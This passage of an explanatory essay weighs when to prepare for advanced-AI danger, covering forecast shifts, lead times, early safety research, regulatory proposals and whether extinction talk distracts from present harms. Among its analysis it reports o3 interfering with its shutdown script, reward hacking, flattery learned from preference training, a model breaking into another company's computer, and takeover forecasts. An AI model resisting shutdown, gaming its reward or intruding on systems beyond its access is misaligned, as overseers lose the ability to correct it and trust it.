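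Then the forecast dates moved much earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved some of them earlier, and on November 10 the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

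| When | What they forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI, medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI, medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |

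The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. The speedup also seems to count against the joint statement's expectation that research would accelerate only modestly before strong AGI, although the statement did not define how much would be dramatic.

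METR's figure is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution at a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors.

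These forecasters moved their dates back by years and then forward again within twelve months. Lifland's median for strong AGI was 2035 in November 2025, and a year later he and his co-authors gave something very similar at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group publishes its mistakes, which few others do. But another such swing, in either direction, would not be very surprising, so the update is weak evidence for any particular year, though it is good evidence that a very early date is possible.

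A confident forecast that the danger is far off, like Ng's 2015 remark about hundreds or thousands of years, would be just as hard to defend. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the Riemann proof and the evidence of AI speeding up AI research had spooked many in the industry.

### How fast the rest of the world moves

Also on November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which introduces their new research organization. They agree that AI will be transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organizations can adapt. For example, clinical trials still take years even if AI finds promising drugs much faster. They want to ask how to make the trials faster and better, while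 others treat the delay as the end of the discussion.

They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In July, Narayanan had said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the normal technology view is right unless and until the trend breaks, perhaps through self-improving AI. That exception could make the view impossible to refute, but in the joint statement he and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

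The record of driverless cars partly supports them. Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in Phoenix in 2020, and in 2025 it operated in five US cities. Regulation and the cost of building a fleet slowed it down, but so did the technology, which still can't reliably handle a closed freeway lane.

Brooks gives a counterexample from outside AI that he failed to foresee. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions in 2018. Eight years later the total was 582, having grown by about 38% a year, which is extremely fast for such a complex machine. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those flights, so it didn't have to wait for outside demand.

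AI companies are in a similar position when they use AI to do AI research. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a lab can give its latest model to its own researchers the same day. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore better evidence that a gradual loss of human control over the economy would take decades than that a dangerous system inside a lab is a long way off. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that strong AGI can't be built in a lab alone, because it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. The Kirgis study gives them some support, since its agents weren't limited by computing power and still failed to identify when a research question was properly answered.

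## How early preparation has to begin

Whether there is time to wait depends on how long protection takes to prepare as well as how far off the danger is. Ng bases his case for waiting on the danger's distance when he compares it to overpopulation on Mars.

### A danger fifteen years away

If a danger arrives in year A and protection against it takes L years to develop, work has to start by year A − L. Nobody knows A, so planners have to ask how likely the danger is to arrive before the protection is ready. If work starts in year S, that is the chance that A is less than S + L.

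Suppose, with invented figures, that a protection takes eight years to develop and that the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point from 5 to 25 years from now. Work that starts today finishes in year 8, so it is too late if the danger arrives between years 5 and 8. The chance of that is 3/20, or 15%. The table gives the same calculation for later starts, for a protection that takes only two years, and for a danger arriving 1 to 11 years from now.

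| Work starts | Danger in 5–25 years, 8-year protection | Danger in 5–25 years, 2-year protection | Danger in 1–11 years, 8-year protection | Danger in 1–11 years, 2-year protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15% | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| In 3 years | 30% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| In 6 years | 45% | 15% | 100% | 70% |

In the distant case, the danger is fifteen years away on average. A planner who relied on that average would count seven years to spare, wait six and expect to finish a year early, but would have a 45% chance of finishing too late.

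If the protection is equally likely to take four years or twelve, this uncertainty about the lead time raises the chance of being unready after starting today from 15% to 17.5%. But if the danger has only an even chance of ever arriving, all the percentages halve.

If a protection takes only two years to prepare, people lose nothing by waiting three years when the danger is distant. They could even wait for a clear sign of danger, as long as it came at least two years ahead. The same sign would be of little use for a protection that takes eight years.

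In the near case, a protection that takes eight years to develop will probably be late even if work starts today. People would then need a protection they can develop faster, or more time. Delaying the danger by a year would lower the chance of being late from 70% to 60%.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. If Christiano is right, then without a pause, almost any protection that people haven't yet started on will come too late.

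Lead times range from weeks to decades. Waymo can change the software in its whole fleet in two weeks. An American inventor applied for a patent on an airbag in 1952, but US law didn't require front airbags in all new cars until 1997. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

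Nobody knows how long it will take to make a superintelligent system safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to do this with high confidence. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development.

### The case for waiting

Waiting makes sense when it shortens the work by more than the length of the wait. Suppose that in three years researchers will have better systems to study, and that these will turn an eight-year job into a four-year one. Work that starts then will finish in year 7, a year before work that starts today, and in the distant case the chance of being unready falls from 15% to 10%. A speedup that large is plausible in a young field. Researchers can now run an experiment on deception in an afternoon that nobody could have run in 2015.

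Early work may also prepare for the wrong kind of system. Someone worried about advanced AI in 2010 would probably not have guessed that it would grow out of software trained to predict text.

Rules are riskier than research, because people have to obey them even if the forecast behind them was wrong. Littman's example of airbags shows this. US regulators wrote their airbag standard when few Americans wore seat belts, so it required airbags to protect an unbelted man of average size, and manufacturers designed them to inflate very forcefully. Between 1990 and 2008 airbags killed more than 290 people, most of them children, in low-speed crashes. They also saved tens of thousands of lives, so the rule was still worth having, but it could have done less harm if regulators had foreseen how many people would soon wear belts.

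Restricting encryption was more clearly a mistake. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption, fearing that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But many websites still accepted the weakened keys that software makers had added for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

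Early rules can also lock in categories that soon stop making sense. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that classes all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk. Such a law would treat a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that decides who gets hired.

The alternative to early preparation is to respond to failures as they happen. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. They could learn from the crash because the market survived it. The case for waiting is much weaker if the first serious failure might be irreversible.

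### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

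In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a real nuisance, and tarring the roads solved it. Nobody on the commission could have foreseen suburbs where it is hard to live without a car.

The dilemma is awkward for both sides of the AI dispute. Detailed rules written now may address the wrong problems, but by the time the danger is plain, thousands of firms may be unable to buy supplies without the system that has gone wrong.

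Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and to look out for signs that they need correcting. On that view, an AI law that expires after three years is better than a permanent one, because legislators have to reconsider it. The same advice counts against letting any one AI system become so widely embedded that nobody can remove it.

### What became of the early safety work

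Ng said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI, and Littman thought it was too early for specific mechanisms. Other people did such work anyway, and we can now check the results of some of it.

Outside AI, early work has sometimes helped against a threat nobody had yet seen. In 2017, researchers studying MERS, a coronavirus that had killed several hundred people, published a way to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. When a different coronavirus appeared, it was similar enough that vaccine makers could use the same method, and the first vaccines were in use in the United States within a year.

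The best example in AI safety also dates from 2017, when Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human preferences. They wanted a system to learn goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write down. A person watched two clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices, using the formula

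P(person prefers A to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

If A scores one point higher than B, for instance, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The main system then trained to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT came out that November, five years after the backflip.

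It is harder to say whether the method made AI safer overall. The method made chatbots more helpful and less abusive, but it also made them popular, which drew money into the race to build stronger ones. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the method can teach a model to flatter, and eight states now accuse ChatGPT of harmful flattery.

Other early work has been used much less. Around the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoning system should behave. Its best-known result, published in 2016, is a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, but it is far too slow for practical use. In another paper, the institute's researchers tried to write down a goal that would make a system let people switch it off, without giving it a reason to cause its own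 shutdown. They didn't find one that worked. Developers no longer write goals into models by hand, so even a working goal might have been hard to apply. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

The question about shutdown turned out to matter. Palisade was testing much the same thing when o3 interfered with its shutdown script. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, warned that systems might learn to score well on the measure used to reward them without doing what their makers intended. Anthropic was still studying this problem in 2025. In both cases, early researchers identified a real problem but did not solve it.

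Researchers had tried the method that proved useful on working systems, while the theory was about systems that didn't exist. This partly supports Littman, but the working systems could be very primitive. Researchers developed the technique using video games and a simulated robot, and it now shapes chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people. The institute behind the unsuccessful theory spent only a few million dollars a year, which makes research a much smaller gamble than regulation when nobody knows what is coming.

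### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would put much of the early effort into making society more resilient. They contrast this with what they call extraordinary intervention, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some of their products. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it

- restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened
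- burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency orders.

They argue that such measures are burdensome even when they work. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals can catch up within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to keep adding controls on models anyone can download, on access to other models, and perhaps on the movement of researchers.

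Resilience can be built without knowing where an attack will come from. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at installing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have weak defenses. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. These measures would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

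Their argument is mainly about people misusing AI. It partly applies to an AI system acting on its own, which would also have to break into computers or obtain materials. It applies less to a misaligned system that already has the access it needs inside a lab, or to people slowly losing influence over their own institutions.

Resilience also takes a long time to build, because so many organizations have to act. Many health care organizations were slow to replace Epic's first sepsis tool. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at this kind of work. They note that both camps want transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that no concrete federal action had followed. Hardening thousands of hospitals and local governments could easily take a decade, so people who prefer resilience have as much reason as anyone to start early.

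### What people now propose

The current proposals differ widely in how much they would cost if the danger turned out not to be real.

| Proposal | What it could gain | Cost if the danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Earlier warning | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| Outside testing | Earlier warning and pressure to fix problems | Fees, some delay, an advantage for big companies |
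| Waiting periods and power to block training | Months of extra time | Months without better AI, and some harmless models blocked |
| A ban on superintelligence | Years of extra time, if it holds worldwide | The benefits of advanced AI for as long as it lasts |

California passed a law in 2025 that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that federal law go further by requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting.

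The main weakness of reporting is that companies can report only what they notice, and Anthropic took seven months to discover a break-in by one of its own models. Reports also don't prevent harm by themselves, although lawsuits give companies a reason to act on what they find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

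Amodei would also require government agencies, or firms they license, to test frontier models. He would place independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access employees have. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026), who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors keep on site.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that hurt their smaller competitors. He argued that the costs are fixed, so a large lab can absorb them, but a business with many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his argument in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and note that safety advocates see dangers in small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. The advocates' point is fair, but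 regulating small models would worsen the problem Sacks describes, because the rules would cover the companies least able to pay. Limiting the rules to the few largest developers would avoid most of the cost but miss some of the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that abilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. The November essay adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

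Lifland's group estimates that a 60–90 day wait from January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the group generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. In the near case of the worked example, five extra months would lower the chance of being unready only from 70% to 66% with an eight-year protection, and from 10% to 6% with a two-year protection. So a wait of this length mostly helps with protections that are nearly ready.

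Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving abilities, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since a delay can take away much of a company's lead without making anyone much safer.

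The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and he wants to stop the car. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, then resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses.

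Others worry that the plan goes too far. Parekh points out that the power to block training comes close to requiring a license to train. Lifland supports the power but doesn't see how officials could avoid contested judgments when no one can yet measure the risks well. Delay would also harm people if AI would have cured their diseases sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

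By Kapoor and Narayanan's standards, the plan is precautionary but otherwise fairly ordinary. It restricts the companies that build the systems and asks Congress to pass a law. In November Kapoor and colleagues themselves wrote that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they object to making the status quo a goal. Congress has been slow to take up the idea. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, only a voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House.

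Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill in September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill, which has not become law, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had written rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be shut down. The government would also seek similar bans abroad.

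In the near case above, a ban that held everywhere for seven years would cut from 70% to zero the chance that a protection taking eight years to prepare would be ready too late. If the ban held only in the United States, a developer elsewhere could still build the dangerous system, which is why the bill's supporters want international agreements.

But the bill may cover AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that it also bans any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do that. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI.

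In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. It would give up less if the danger proved unreal, but Congress would still have to define how much use of AI in developing AI counts as a crime. As Amodei notes, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, and at the other extreme a model might one day build its successor without any human involvement.

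## Whether work on one concern takes from the other or helps it

Congress has little time for AI, and much of it would go to preventing a catastrophe under the proposals in the bills and essays of autumn 2026. Some people see that as a drawback in itself, however large the danger turns out to be. They argue that attention to extreme AI risk reduces attention to present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

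### A thousand other worries

Ethan Mollick makes this claim without denying the danger. In November 2026 he told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that he worries about a thousand other things that are already going to happen. He said that if panic about AI becomes panic about everyone dying, people won't be able to talk about anything else. He wants a policy that encourages companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he wants people to discuss how the same technology can damage schools or tutor every child. Companies and schools are making these choices now, and some will be hard to reverse.

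Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that policymakers and researchers had fewer and fewer resources, so they should devote most of their time to more urgent risks than misalignment. It accepted that misalignment is a real problem that someone will eventually have to solve. It also assumed that there was plenty of time, because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That assumption was out of date within about a year, but the argument about resources doesn't depend on it.

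Few congressional aides can draft an AI bill, and few reporters can judge one. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, as Richards and colleagues pointed out in *Noema*, so a whole country can end up discussing one thing. Extinction is more dramatic than AI harms that are certain but dull, and it could easily draw attention away from them.

Concern about extinction could also draw attention to near-term failures. A frightening story about AI might take attention from taxes or housing rather than from other AI problems, and someone who starts reading about extinction might go on to read about biased hiring software. We need evidence to tell whether the two concerns help each other more than they compete for attention.

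### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

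Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the first group should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers also report results adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings. "Unclear" marks effects that, after the adjustment, could easily be due to chance.

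| What people rated | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Only the last row gives the distraction hypothesis any support. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted result just missed the 5% threshold. The third study didn't find the same fall. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the second study's but not a small one. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. The paper's title therefore slightly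 overstates its results, though an effect that small would hardly matter.

Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is not "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, went further than the evidence allows, concluding from the study that the claim that such discussion distracts from present problems "simply is not true".

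A larger problem is that the experiments didn't make the concerns compete for limited attention, which is supposed to cause the distraction. Participants answered a separate question about each concern, so answering one left no less room for the next, whereas front pages and Senate hearings have limited space and time. Mollick's complaint is about what people discuss and make policy on, so he could be right even if every number in the table is correct. The participants also read just five headlines, once. Nobody has run the experiment with months of coverage like that of autumn 2026.

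Campaigners might have their own reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not kept the public mobilized for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Most of the researchers work for advocacy or campaign organizations, so they have experience persuading the public but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, someone who wants action on the long-range concern would do well to start with harms that people already recognize.

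### Where the money comes from

Donors worried about catastrophic AI risk are giving much more than before. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, which itself makes grants, lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the largest funder. It gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, though both figures include some grants for catastrophic risks other than AI. Manifund expects Longview Philanthropy's giving to rise from $60 million to $200 million, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to about $250 million. Some of the money passes through more than one funder, so adding up such figures would overstate the total.

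Present harms attract less philanthropy, though there seems to be no comparable running total for them, and most of the available figures are from 2023. In May of that year, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Three months later, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how long they would take to spend it.

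So at least some of this funding rose after extinction became a big story in 2023, though there is no way to know whether it would have risen more without the story. But the two concerns mostly have different donors. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If it gave less to AI safety, the money would be more likely to go to another of its causes, such as malaria prevention, than to the Algorithmic Justice League. The long-range concern may well take money from other good causes without taking any from work on present AI harms.

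Donors matter even less for fixing reliability failures. Waymo pays its own engineers to keep its cars out of closed lanes because it can't run a freeway service otherwise, and Epic improved its sepsis tool because hospitals are its customers. Foundations don't have to choose between funding those repairs and funding research on deceptive AI. Philanthropy and public money matter more where the people harmed aren't paying customers, as with the Dutch parents.

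The two concerns compete more directly for people. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers up to $200,000 to someone who moves into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Everyone who accepts leaves other work, which for some could have been auditing hospital software. It would be useful to know what they did before.

### What researchers publish

Research on AI safety has also grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a dataset announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers all 55,794 papers accepted by the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. AI safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with one 2026 conference still to come.

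Most of the growth came from papers with no known link to a safety organization or funder. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. Most of the work is also more ordinary than the label "safety" suggests. Of 2,328 safety papers over the whole period, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 298 were about robustness to hostile inputs, and only 34 were about scheming and deception.

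Other counts differ because people define safety research differently. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at 2% of all AI research in 2024, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). But the observatory's *AI safety* page says American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, so its definition of safety must be broad.

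Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. The two fields are about the same size, and together with the mixed papers they make up only 6.3% of the total. If safety research is taking researchers from other work, the remaining 94% is a much larger source than ethics.

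However, the division between AI ethics and AI safety research doesn't match the one between a robotaxi's failures and a rogue AI. Ethics researchers mostly study bias, fairness and accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,550 papers from the two fields and placed noisy data, distribution shift and the dangers of robots under safety. Someone who studies why cars miss lane closures would probably count as a safety researcher, so growth in safety research can include growth in work on reliability failures.

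Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that the two fields rarely work together, with 83.1% of collaborations between people in the same field. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the fields, so Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general. About half of the authors with two or more papers had also used vocabulary from both fields, so the separation is real but less severe than the 83.1% figure suggests.

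Separation also makes direct competition less likely, since people who attend different conferences and apply to different foundations seldom lose a grant to each other. But it may also lead researchers in each field to spend years rediscovering what those in the other already know.

### The distraction argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the distraction hypothesis out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of extinction leads to

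- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- tech executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves
- companies steering public discussion toward future risks
- political leaders writing bills about future AI.

The second premise is that talk that has these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect attributed to talk of extinction has happened, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but so were tobacco and energy executives in their own fields, and they usually played risks down. Companies and politicians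 also kept responding to present harms. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 over biased output that its chief executive called unacceptable. The same year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a company might have to choose between removing toxic material from its training data, which would help with present harms, and doing research that would help more with hidden aims.

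Their criticism of the causal claims is convincing, but the evidence that no distraction has occurred is thin. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Some of their evidence comes from a 2023 review of policy, web searches, social media followers, grants and parallels with environmentalism. Its author, who works in AI governance and sides more with the people worried about extinction, considered each kind of evidence weak. In the search data, for example, when interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and interest in most other topics hardly changed.

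The same reviewer concluded that the distraction argument isn't worth having, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would also agree about distraction. But Mollick accepts the danger and still objects, though the reviewer may be right about people who think the danger is imaginary.

Both sides can cite what governments have done so far. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as more extreme risks. At the British summit that autumn, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers. Brookings noted that policymakers had moved away from the subject by the Paris summit of February 2025.

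Since then the second effect on the list has become more plausible. Amodei, an AI executive, wrote the most discussed proposals for AI law in autumn 2026. But he asked Congress for binding rules, not self-regulation, and Congress has been slow to act. Showing that his campaign distracted legislators would require finding a bill on jobs or biased software that stalled because of it. I know of no such bill, but the campaign could also have kept bills from being written, and that would leave no record.

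### Cones and racing games

Research can help with both concerns at once where the failures have the same technical cause. Both kinds of failure often happen because a system meets conditions that its training or tests didn't include. They can also happen because the measure a system optimizes differs from what people want. Brookings describes an agent that developers meant to win a racing game but trained to collect points, so it learned to go in circles picking them up. A planner that gives a row of cones too little weight against other hazards has a milder version of the same fault.

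Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study, including distribution shift, models nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. The two groups ask different questions about these risks. When conditions change, for example, ethics researchers ask whether software still treats people fairly, while safety researchers ask whether it still works. One of the two authors did all the sorting, so another reader might have sorted differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers are becoming more like ethics papers, but they warn that this may only be because AI writing tools make everyone's abstracts sound alike.

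Each field could use some of the other's methods. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability to find out why a model treats groups differently. Ethics researchers, in turn, have experience involving affected people in a system's design, which could help developers decide whose values a more powerful system should follow.

Progress on reliability can also make the long-range problem harder. Companies don't let an agent manage their accounts while it loses passwords and books the wrong flight. Once it stops making such mistakes, they will give it more money and access and supervise it less. If the agent also has an unintended aim, fixing those mistakes will have made it more dangerous.

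### Four tools from older industries

Engineers in other industries have worked for decades on how to trust a machine that nobody can test completely. One of their tools is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. UL 4600, a standard that Philip Koopman helped write, applies the idea to self-driving cars. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has roughly the same form, giving claims and reasons to believe each one. The form is easy to apply to AI, but the evidence is much weaker. Waymo can point to 271 million driverless miles, while METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

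Incident reporting carries over too, though AI incidents are easier to miss than car crashes, which leave a wreck and often a third party with a reason to complain. When a model breaks into another company's computer, the only evidence may be a line in a log.

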